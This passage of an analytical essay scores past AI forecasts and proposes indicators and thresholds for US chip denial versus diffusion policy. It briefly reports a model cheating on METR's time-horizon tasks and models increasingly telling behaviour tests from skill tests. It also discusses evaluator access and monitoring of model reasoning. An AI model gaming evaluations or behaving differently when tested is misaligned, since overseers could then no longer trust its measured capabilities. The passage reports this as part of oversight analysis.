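| Google memo: people won't pay for closed models when free ones are comparable | None | Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in half a year | Missed |
| Marcus: price wars | End of 2024 | Prices had fallen steeply by the deadline | Met |
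| Marcus: no GPT-5 and no massive advance | End of 2024 | There was no GPT-5, but o1 was a large advance | Partly met |
| Marcus: modest lasting adoption by companies | End of 2024 | Fewer than one in ten American firms used AI at the deadline | Met |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: strong pressure to make models smaller | None | Cheap models shrank, but the best probably grew | Partly met |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: scaling alone won't lead to AGI | None | Nobody had built an undisputed AGI | Not yet due |
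| Acemoglu: AI adds at most about 0.7% to productivity | 2034 | The data could not yet show it | Not yet due |
| Ding: the countries that spread AI best gain most | Decades | It was too early to tell | Not yet due |

### Computing, money and capability

Aschenbrenner's best forecasts were about computing. In Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he started from the cluster that trained GPT-4, equal to about 10,000 H100 chips in 2022, and assumed that the largest cluster would grow roughly 3.2-fold a year:

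10,000 × 3.2⁴ ≈ 1 million chips in 2026

Amodei's cost forecast describes much the same cluster, so the two forecasts should not count as independent successes. He said clusters "may" pass $10 billion in 2026, but added that he thought they would. SemiAnalysis valued Microsoft's contracts for over 10 gigawatts of computing at about $300 billion. At that price, a cluster the size of Colossus 2 would be worth about $28 billion.

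Aschenbrenner's next prediction is a cluster ten times larger, with 10 million H100s, in about 2028. Meta's Hyperion would be well short of that, at 3.7 million. SemiAnalysis argues that SpaceX will have 10 gigawatts in 2027, which would be enough power, though perhaps not all at one site.

He expected AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, and it may do so sooner. But Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded frontier laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the investment is therefore going to things other than a race to superintelligence, such as running ordinary AI products.

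Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was closer than its mark suggests. He noted that OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled in six months to $2 billion in February 2024. At that pace, it would have reached $64 billion in August 2026 and about $76 billion at the end of September. Press reports put the actual figure at over $40 billion in mid-August and, less reliably, near $70 billion in late September. He was wrong to expect a company like Google or Microsoft to earn $100 billion from AI products by mid-2026, though OpenAI and Anthropic combined have probably passed that figure.

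Amodei was too optimistic about SWE-bench. The best score had risen from about 3% to 50% in ten months, and he thought it would probably reach 90% in another year. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released at the deadline, scored about 81%. Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the shortfall. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found that at least 16% of the problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, so a model that had not seen the answers in training could hardly have scored above 84%.

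The deadline for the most important capability predictions is the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner wrote in the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of *Situational Awareness* that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Later in the chapter he wrote, less cautiously, that "we are on course for AGI by 2027". Amodei defined "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with the ability to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. AI has since proved some unsolved theorems, but it did poorly on the open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues gave it.

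Amodei's forecast has moved back only slightly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that he strongly believed AI of this kind would arrive within a year or two. That moves his earliest date from 2026 to 2027 but leaves his latest date about the same.

### A government project by 2028

*Situational Awareness* (chapter IV, "The Project") predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. In 2026 Congress rejected a far smaller funding request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office.

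He expected a slow start, so it damages his forecast less than it seems to. The US government formed a committee on uranium in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his experiments, about $135,000 in today's money. The full-scale effort to build a bomb began in December 1941. Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force could also lead to a much larger effort, or it could lead to nothing more.

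The phrase "some form" is also vague. Aschenbrenner allows that the laboratories' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's. If an ordinary defence contract were enough, the forecast would already have come true, since Dubach reports that Anthropic had signed one worth $200 million. A fair test in 2028 should require either the merger or public spending on the scale Aschenbrenner described.

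Dubach reviewed evidence up to May 2026 and found that most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts had come true or were on track, while most of his political ones had not. Dubach also counted looser export controls against Aschenbrenner, but that judgment already needs revising because the Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on Chinese access to American chips.

### Secrets and rivals

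Aschenbrenner predicted in Situational Awareness that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Outsiders can't check this prediction because successful theft usually stays secret. A later commentary in War on the Rocks still called the most advanced American AI research "critically vulnerable to theft and sabotage". But China got a major breakthrough without any known theft. Aschenbrenner thought new training methods would be decisive once laboratories ran short of internet text. Seven months after he wrote, DeepSeek released a reasoning model trained with such a method.

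He also expected "far more divergence" between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models. He wrote that a few American laboratories would be "way ahead" unless their secrets leaked at once. That exception makes the claim very hard to refute, because he can attribute any close race to leaks. Taken at face value, the claim was wrong. The top American laboratories are about level. Covino and Delaney's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites experts who put China 7 to 10 months behind, and the best evidence from 2026 suggests a similar gap of 6 to 9 months.

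The Google memo made nearly the opposite forecast. It said that open models were closing the gap "astonishingly quickly", but they have stayed three or four months behind on average. Closed models are therefore not "way ahead", but their lead has been large enough to keep the memo's other forecast from coming true. The memo warned that people would not pay for a restricted model if free ones were about as good, and customers now pay Anthropic billions. A defender could say that the free models never became good enough to test this, but that would mean the gap did not close as the memo predicted.

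### Prices, adoption and the economy

Marcus did well, though he had the easiest deadline, less than ten months away. Aschenbrenner reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had cut its prices for GPT-4-level performance by a factor of four to six in about a year, and that a nearly comparable Google model cost 57 to 85 times less than the original GPT-4. Marcus's forecast of modest adoption was also right, though few people who followed the Census figures in early 2024 would have predicted otherwise.

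His forecast of a plateau did worse. OpenAI released no GPT-5 in 2024, but its models kept improving. By December, o1 had covered about two thirds of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the ECI.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They may be right, but even an undisputed AGI might not refute the claim, because laboratories have combined bigger models with new training methods, more thinking time and tools. Aschenbrenner made a more useful forecast about scaling. He accepted that a shortage of training data could stall progress, but guessed that laboratories would find a way round it, and so far they have. Narayanan and Kapoor were half right about model size. Many popular models are small and cheap, but Claude Mythos was probably several times larger than its predecessor.

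Acemoglu's estimate is the easiest to reproduce. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would profitably take over or assist within ten years by the average saving on those tasks:

4.6% of tasks × about 15% lower costs ≈ 0.7% higher productivity

Acemoglu's predicted ten-year total works out to less than 0.1% a year. Saving half the workers in AI-using firms 5% of their time would exceed that total, though the comparison is rough because his measure also accounts for capital. But an effect this small is hard to find in noisy data, so economists may still disagree in 2034 about whether he was right.

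Even less of Ding's book can be scored yet, because the competition it describes would last for decades. Slow adoption in 2026 fits his theory but doesn't test it, because the theory is about which countries gain power, not how many firms use AI.

### Which camp did better at what

The race camp predicted computing and investment more accurately, and on the whole it was right to expect rapid progress in capability. The other camp was more accurate about prices and adoption, and came closer than Aschenbrenner on how closely rivals would follow. The exceptions are that Amodei's SWE-bench prediction was wrong and the Google memo did not predict that closed models would sell so well.

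These marks don't show who was the best forecaster. Forecasters mostly wrote about what they understood best, so Marcus, for example, wasn't tested on cluster sizes. Some correct predictions were also easier to make than others. Aschenbrenner's figures for clusters and investment partly extended projects and industry forecasts that were already public, and Dubach thinks readers of a few specialist newsletters could have worked out most of his technical predictions. Price cuts had already begun when Marcus predicted price wars.

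Later forecasts suggest that neither camp's optimism or caution is reliable. The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and graded its predictions for 2025 early the next year. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score that summer was about 75%.

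By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had calculated from METR's study that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had placed five months later. The scenario, which had earlier looked about 50% too fast, now looked five months too slow. The two assessments measure different things, and the second relies on METR's uncertain estimate. The group examined several explanations for its own forecasting model's error but could not reach a firm conclusion.

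The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters had underestimated AI progress. In a tournament it ran in 2022, the typical superforecaster (a person with an excellent record on other questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The typical AI expert gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached that level in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that its median expert still seemed to substantially underestimate progress on benchmarks. These results are a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will soon stop improving, but the questions covered AI's performance on tests, so the results don't show what a state can do with it.

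### From capability to power

In a 2026 RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues warn that too few forecasts have been resolved to tell how reliable the field's forecasters are. They also distinguish capability from its deployment and from the changes in society that follow. In a survey they cite, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. Question wording probably explains some of this 69-year gap, since framing alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. Even so, a researcher could be right about the first date and wrong about the second by decades.

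A forecast of decisive power has the same two parts:

chance of decisive power = chance that the capability arrives × chance that it brings decisive power if it arrives

Suppose an analyst thinks the capability has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of bringing decisive power. Her estimate for decisive power is then 10%. If Aschenbrenner's record persuades her to raise the first figure to 90%, her estimate rises to 18%. Even if she became certain that the capability would arrive, her estimate would rise only to 20%, unless the record also gave her reason to raise the second figure.

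Aschenbrenner expected the leader's rivals to fall much further behind than they have so far. This matters because a leader can use its advantage only if rivals stay behind. But the result gives sceptics only weak support, because rivals have kept up while people still did most of the important work in AI research, and the superweapon argument is about what happens once they no longer do.

At least one of his strategic forecasts has a rough date. He wrote that by the early 2030s the entire US arsenal would "probably be obsolete" and need wholesale replacement. The US Navy expects its first Columbia-class missile submarine to start patrols around then, so if he is right, the submarine will be obsolete almost as soon as it enters service.

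## Why the indicators may not separate the two worlds until late

Aschenbrenner's forecast that the American arsenal will be obsolete by the early 2030s will be easy to check then, but governments have to decide what to build long before that. Much of the other evidence that could decide between the superweapon view and the general-purpose view is also likely to arrive late, for five main reasons. Each has an example from 2026.

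### Similar early signs

On both views, AI will help researchers before it replaces them, so until then we should expect much the same news whichever view is right. Anthropic's doubled pace, for example, fits both. In a statement in ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The two views differ mainly on what happens once it can. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability for the superweapon world. If she gives a speed-up like Anthropic's a 60% chance in that world and a 40% chance in the general-purpose one, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and seeing the speed-up raises her probability to only 27%.

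### Models and findings the public can't see

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. Model 2 was at least three months old when METR published its study on 5 November. Anthropic has recently gained 29 points a year on its own index, so three months of progress is about seven points, nearly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Anyone who judges the company by its released models may therefore underestimate it by several points. Laboratories can also run their models on far more computing power than customers do. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, puts the difference at something like 10,000-fold, which is a loose guess.

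Outsiders who are given access can't report everything they see. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause of the continued fast pace. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

A reader who gets a conclusion without the evidence should change her mind less. Suppose a laboratory's internal data would look alarming with a probability of 50% in the superweapon world and 5% in the general-purpose one, a ratio of 10. The evaluators raise the alarm 90% of the time when the data justify it, and 15% of the time when they don't. The probability of an alarm is then:

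superweapon world: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 52.5%

general-purpose world: 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 18.75%

The likelihood ratio falls to 2.8. An analyst who starts at 20% would rise to 71% if she saw the alarming data herself and read them correctly, but only to 41% if she relied on what the evaluators reported.

### Tests that run out

METR's time horizons worked well while the tasks were much harder than the models could handle. The newsletter Understanding AI gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. By the spring of 2026 the best models had reached 16 hours, and METR calls its readings above that level unreliable.

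A test with few long tasks can't distinguish a good model from a much better one. If a test has five tasks of 20 hours each, and b is set to 1 in METR's curve for simplicity, a model with a 40-hour horizon would solve 3.3 of them on average and a model with a 300-hour horizon would solve 4.7. Luck on one or two tasks could therefore hide a more than sevenfold difference in horizon.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In June, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The high estimate is about 25 times the low one, a difference of 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

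Fox argues in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that policymakers should watch the slope of the curve rather than whether the latest model is at 12 hours or 16. That is sensible when the uncertainty is a few hours, but the uncertainty about Sol is large enough to change the slope. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at about 12 hours. Depending on the estimate used for Sol, horizons either stayed flat from then until June or doubled about once a month. METR's longer tasks from November raise the measurement ceiling, but they don't settle which attempts should count.

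### Late statistics

Wars and economic statistics provide evidence about older models. The campaign against Iran began on 28 February, so its first weeks tested models released by then. If Anthropic kept up its pace of 29 points a year, its best model in late November scored about 22 points higher than its best model in February, nearly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The stalemate is therefore better evidence about the models of early 2026 than about those of late 2026.

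Economists at least get new figures every quarter, though the government may revise them by half a point or more. But a statistic about last year's models is 29 points out of date at Anthropic's new pace, compared with 15 at the old pace.

### Policies that change the evidence

Sarma and colleagues write in their RAND report that one of the field's problems is that forecasts affect what they predict. For example, Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. If no disastrous attack follows, Mythos may have been less dangerous than Anthropic thought, or the defenders may have fixed the flaws in time.

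The American chip rule of November 2026 has a similar effect on the evidence about China. Suppose that without the rule, China would have a 60% chance of falling further behind over the next year in the superweapon world and a 20% chance in the general-purpose one. Falling behind would then be 3 times as likely in the superweapon world. If the rule independently has a 50% chance of making China fall further behind, the probabilities rise to 80% and 60%, and the ratio drops to 1.33. An analyst who forgets about the rule will greatly overestimate how strongly a growing gap favors the superweapon world.

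### How weak evidence adds up

Weak evidence still counts, and someone who collects enough of it could in principle become confident. Suppose an analyst starts at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and makes ten independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.1:

0.25 × 1.1¹⁰ = 0.65, or a probability of 39%

One observation with a ratio of 20 does much more:

0.25 × 20 = 5, or a probability of 83%

She would need 32 independent observations with a ratio of 1.1 to get as far.

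Real indicators are rarely independent. Todd's newsletter gives an example from before METR's study. Outsiders thought Mythos was on trend on Epoch's index, while it looked well ahead of trend on Anthropic's version. A commenter there points out that both readings used the same data from Anthropic, so treating them as two observations would count one set of scores twice.

If every pair of n indicators has a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation for what they are worth is:

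equivalent independent observations = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten indicators provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones. They raise the analyst's estimate from 20% to 23%, whereas ten independent indicators would raise it to 39%. Collecting more adds little, because at that correlation even a thousand indicators would provide less evidence than two independent ones.

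An observation with a ratio of 20 has to be something that would almost never happen in the general-purpose world, such as an event with a 60% chance in one world and 3% in the other. The obvious candidates are a leader that pulls away from every rival for a year after automating its research, and a state that disarms a prepared major power. The second would come too late to be a warning. The first might leave some time:

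time left to act = time from automated research to decisive power − time needed to confirm that rivals are not keeping up

If decisive power comes 18 months after automation and confirmation takes 12 months, governments have six months left to act, and if decisive power takes only a year, they have none. Even six months is too short to replace the controls of a power grid, which takes years.

### Faster research as an early warning

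There is good reason, however, to expect an earlier signal. According to the superweapon view, AI has to speed up research before that research can produce anything decisive, so outsiders should see the acceleration first. Sarma and colleagues call this acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

METR's Anthropic study allows a rough test of this reply. In early May 2026, six months before the study came out, an attentive outsider already had plenty of evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had fitted several curves to four measures of progress, tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. But it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Another Epoch AI analysis dated the speed-up in its index to April 2024, well before AI was doing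 much research.

Anthropic's index had also given some evidence for the right answer in April, but the size of the speed-up depended heavily on when the faster period was taken to begin. Staff surveys did not persuade everyone either. wunan's page on LessWrong quotes a summary of an earlier Anthropic model report, in which heavy AI users reported a median twofold speed-up and scores on all the company's tests of AI research skill were close to the ceiling. One commenter rejected the twofold figure, reasonably at the time, because METR's trial had shown that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

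Forecasters who studied the public evidence disagreed about what would follow. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He says he relied on public information, but as a co-founder of Anthropic he can't set aside what he knows from inside the company. Before METR's study, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at just under 30%, almost double the previous estimate.

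So an outsider could have suspected in May that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but she could not have ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. She also could not have seen Models 2 to 4, which Anthropic had not finished training. Even much better access did not make the answer obvious. Companies had already shared non-public data on their pace of progress for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, yet thezvi says METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration.

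The reply is partly right. The public learned of the acceleration while AI was still mostly assisting people, and before anyone had gained decisive power from it. But the faster period began around October 2025 and took about 13 months to confirm, and METR could confirm it only because Anthropic gave it access. Confirming that rivals had failed to follow would probably take longer, because it also requires data on them.

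### What would bring the evidence forward

Giving evaluators deep access would help most with redaction and internal models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. In the earlier example, if better access cut the evaluators' false alarms from 15% to 5%, the ratio for an alarm would rise from 2.8 to 5.1.

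One weakness of this arrangement is that the laboratories choose their evaluators. Anthropic also gives newer evaluators less access and requires its approval before they publish. Giving more people access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR's *Updates* records that attackers stole a key to public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let lawmakers see the full evidence without the company's consent, even if the public still could not.

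Regular reporting on internal models would shorten the delay. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to be repeated at intervals, not only when a company launches a product. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. A change in pace would go unreported for an average of six months with annual reviews, but only six weeks with quarterly ones. Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to measure automation in a standard way, but expect them to hesitate because a company that reports alone may suffer for it. If each laboratory published its best internal score every month, outsiders could see how far the public models had fallen behind, and the laboratory would reveal little about its methods.

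Harder tasks would keep the measures useful for longer. If horizons double every four months, a suite that can measure horizons eight times as long as today's best will last a year. Long tasks are slow to prepare because people have to do them first, but the cost is manageable. If three people each spend 200 hours on a task at $150 an hour, it costs $90,000, and 50 such tasks cost $4.5 million. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Sarma and colleagues also recommend private test questions and monthly replacements, which would make it harder to tune models to the tests. The tasks will also need to look like real work. METR found in a November note that recent models are getting better at distinguishing tests of their behaviour from tests of their skill, often because the setting looks fake.

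If Anthropic had all of this in place, evaluators could probably tell within a few months whether its research was still accelerating. They still wouldn't know whether DeepSeek's was, because Anthropic can't show them DeepSeek's unreleased models.

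## Thresholds for shifting strategy between denial and diffusion

The US government will probably have to choose a strategy before it knows whether Chinese laboratories are keeping up. It can still work out how probable a superweapon world has to be before denial is the better bet. Let p be that probability, C the cost of a denial strategy that turns out to be needless, and M the cost of failing to deny when denial was necessary. C includes lost chip sales and slower adoption among allies, and M is the harm a rival could do with decisive power. Denial is the better bet if:

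p × M > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + M)

The threshold is 10% if M is nine times C, and 50% if M and C are equal. An analyst who gives the superweapon world 20%, as in the earlier examples, should favour denial if she thinks M is more than four times C.

People who agree on the evidence can therefore want opposite policies. A chip company, for example, might bear all of C but only a tenth of M, because the rest of the country shares the harm. If M is nine times C, the company's threshold is 53% and the country's is 10%. Sarma and colleagues give a similar example in their RAND report, where a government official and a venture capitalist accept the same forecast but weigh security and innovation differently.

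Both costs are hard to estimate. Sarma and colleagues, who discuss preparation for AGI in general, point out that the harm from excessive caution is easy to underestimate because nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. They also warn that catastrophic risks can seem to justify almost any precaution. Someone who puts M at 1,000 times C should choose denial at a probability of 0.1%, and no evidence about AI is precise enough to rule out a probability that low.

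### When denial fails or provokes the rival

The simple rule assumes that denial works and that the rival does nothing in return. But the rival might steal the model or make its own chips, and it might retaliate. If denial prevents only a fraction e of the harm, and retaliation has an expected cost of R in either world, then:

threshold = (C + R) / (C + e × M)

If M is nine times C and denial prevents a third of the harm, the threshold is 25%. If retaliation is also expected to do as much damage as needless denial, the threshold rises to 50%.

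Retaliation is likely to be worst if human-level AI is close, which is also when denial matters most. Webster writes that in that case Washington should expect Beijing to act aggressively and even violently, because the first country to develop human-level AI would very likely become the permanent superpower.

The threshold also differs between measures. Guarding a laboratory's models against theft is fairly cheap and gives a rival little to complain about, so it makes sense even at a low probability that frontier AI is a superweapon. An embargo on all advanced chips costs far more, so it makes sense only at a higher probability.

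### Webster's three camps

Besides the sprinters and marathoners, Webster describes skeptics, who think human-level AI is decades away if it comes at all. They would spend on ships and long-range weapons instead, and they think allied chip controls could backfire because they hope China will overinvest in AI.

The camps also differ in how well they could recover from a mistake. Sprinters can share the cost with allies by encouraging data centres abroad and loosening chip controls on the Middle East, though this might give Chinese companies access to the chips. Marathoners can prepare for a giant data-centre campus in case a sprint begins. Skeptics can do little except watch, and if they are wrong, the United States might have to spend more to catch up than it would have spent under either of the other strategies.

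Webster recommended the marathoners' strategy in August 2025, partly because human-level AI seemed unlikely to arrive soon. That judgment needs reassessing after METR's findings at Anthropic, and Webster told policymakers to adjust as AI developed. His other reason, that a marathoner can scale AI efforts up or down, is still good.

### Acting before AI reaches the level that matters

Policies take time to work, so a government has to act before AI reaches the level it fears. For a measure that doubles at a steady rate:

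trigger = feared level / 2^(response time / doubling time)

If AI's time horizon doubles every four months and a policy takes a year to work, a government has to act when the horizon reaches one eighth of the level it fears. Suppose it fears AI that can complete a software project of 1,000 working hours, about half a year for one person. It should act when the time horizon reaches 125 hours, or about three working weeks. If the policy takes two years, it should act at 16 hours, which the best models had already reached by spring 2026.

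The trigger also depends on how fast AI is improving. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the trigger for a one-year policy would be about 300 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January update, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, which would lower the trigger to 100 hours. The post also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error uses a large share of computing budgets. If it slows, a government using the 100-hour trigger will impose denial earlier than necessary.

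The response time has to include the time needed to confirm a reading, which for Anthropic's acceleration was about 13 months.

### RAND's triggers and its warning about tripwires

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reassessing policy: AI that completes multi-week software projects on its own, and AI that has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. Either would require planners to revise any scenario in which AGI is far off. The first trigger fits the calculation above, in which AI that can complete three-week projects would be about a year from completing half-year ones.

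The 50% trigger may be less dramatic than it sounds. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. OpenAI likewise says that in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

The RAND report also has a table of five things to monitor: novel reasoning, automation of AI research, economic gains, investment in computing, and sensitive capabilities such as hacking. For each, it gives the current status and the dispute that new evidence would help settle. Aggregate productivity figures, for example, would help settle how far economic change lags behind capability. The table has no numerical triggers, and some of its entries were soon out of date. One describes models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own, but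 in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network.

Sarma and colleagues warn against using these indicators to trigger automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these milestones. They add that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and that experts will dispute their significance when AI crosses them. This is a good argument against an automatic embargo. But a government that makes no commitment can keep putting off a decision by waiting for more studies. It could instead commit to a formal review within 30 days of a trigger and leave the response open.

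Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of the RAND report, and researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. The report offers the two triggers as examples, and 50% is a round number, so neither trigger should carry much weight just because RAND published it.

The report's advice to match each policy to its own kind of evidence is more useful. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, support for innovation should continue regardless of forecasts, and help for workers can follow observed effects on jobs. This approach removes much of the conflict between denial and diffusion, but not for chips, because a country can only export them or withhold them.

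### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the old pace of progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said it did not think that model met the threshold but was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the research.

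METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. If a government had waited from July to November to react, time horizons could have doubled.

A threshold that includes expected progress gives governments more time than one that applies only to finished models. But this threshold covers only Anthropic, and Anthropic itself decides when it has been met. METR's measurement is also too uncertain to be conclusive, and METR made it without unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

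A stricter trigger would be AI that makes major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. METR understood that AI could not yet do this, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

### OpenAI's proposal for pacing

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes comparing laboratories by how well their models learn to predict the next token of a text during pretraining, the first stage of training. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. On a set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability given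 to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI better, for example with a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

Progress may leave little time to agree on such limits. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's log-perplexity has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, it takes less than five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70. A policy that takes a year to work would have to start at about 0.86 to take effect by 0.70, and OpenAI's models have already passed 0.86. The fast trend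 covers only some months of models, so it could easily change.

OpenAI attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. A low score is therefore a reason to prepare for more capable AI, but weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

Pachocki also acknowledges that laboratories test on different data, that nobody knows how low the score can go, and that it misses gains from reasoning at length before answering, which have made models much more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the score a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly right for pacing but prefers it to counting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

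OpenAI's proposal also differs from denial, because the limits would apply to every developer that agreed to them. If only American laboratories agreed, they would lose some of their lead over China.

### A threshold for each indicator

In the table below, values marked "published" come from Anthropic, OpenAI or RAND, and the rest are illustrative. None of the published values would move policy towards diffusion.

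| Indicator | Towards denial | Towards diffusion | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at the leading laboratory | Twice the fastest pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI (published, Anthropic) | Below 1.3 times the old pace for a year | 1.9 times at Anthropic, which says it has met its threshold |
| Share of AI research that AI has automated | Over 50% (published, Sarma and colleagues) | Still under 50% after two more years of better models | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August |
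| Software projects AI completes alone | Projects of several weeks (published, Sarma and colleagues) | Still under 40 hours at the end of 2027 | At least 16 hours in spring 2026, the limit of METR's tests at the time |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | 0.70 (published, OpenAI, as a level to prepare for) | Falling by only about 0.02 a year, for a year | 0.76 or lower, falling by about 0.16 a year |
| American lead over China | Over nine months, with a growing gap in points, at two half-yearly reviews | Under six months at two half-yearly reviews | Six to nine months, possibly growing |
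| Access to the best models | A leading laboratory keeps its best model from all customers for six months | At least two unconnected companies sell each new ability within three months | Three companies sell similar models, but Anthropic had an unreleased one at least three months old |
| Cyber operations | AI takes over most test networks with active defenders, and open-weight models are over a year behind | Most critical systems install fixes within a month | 6 of 10 attempts on a network without defenders, and an open-weight lag of 4 to 7 months |
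| Military use | AI finds over half of a prepared opponent's mobile launchers in a realistic exercise | AI-assisted searches miss most launchers in two more exercises | Missiles on mobile launchers could survive constant surveillance in Iran |
| Economic diffusion | Employment in a large occupation halves within a year, and rivals can't buy the same AI | Half of firms use AI, and productivity grows by 3% a year for two years | 24.6% of American firms use AI, and productivity rose 2.1% in a year |
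| Chinese behaviour | China buys every advanced chip it can and stops releasing open-weight models | China keeps releasing strong models and passing up chips | China has passed up some chips, and its companies still release strong models |

Several of the illustrative values are set well below what would prove that AI is a superweapon. For example, an AI that found half of an opponent's launchers could not disarm that opponent, but once an AI could find nearly all of them, it would be too late for the opponent to start building decoys.

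The first four rows mostly reflect the same surge of progress at two companies, so reaching all four thresholds would be much weaker evidence than reaching four unrelated ones. The lead over China has become harder to interpret since the American chip rule, because the rule could widen the lead whether frontier AI is a superweapon or a general-purpose technology.

Revenue is an earlier sign of demand than productivity figures. Todd calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. However, revenue doesn't show whether a firm has reorganised around AI or only bought subscriptions its staff rarely use.

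A new reading should change a policy only if it moves the probability of a superweapon world across that policy's threshold. In an earlier example, a speed-up like Anthropic's raised an analyst's estimate from 20% to 27%. The new estimate would justify a measure with a threshold of 25%, but not one with a threshold of 50%.

### Measures that make sense in both worlds

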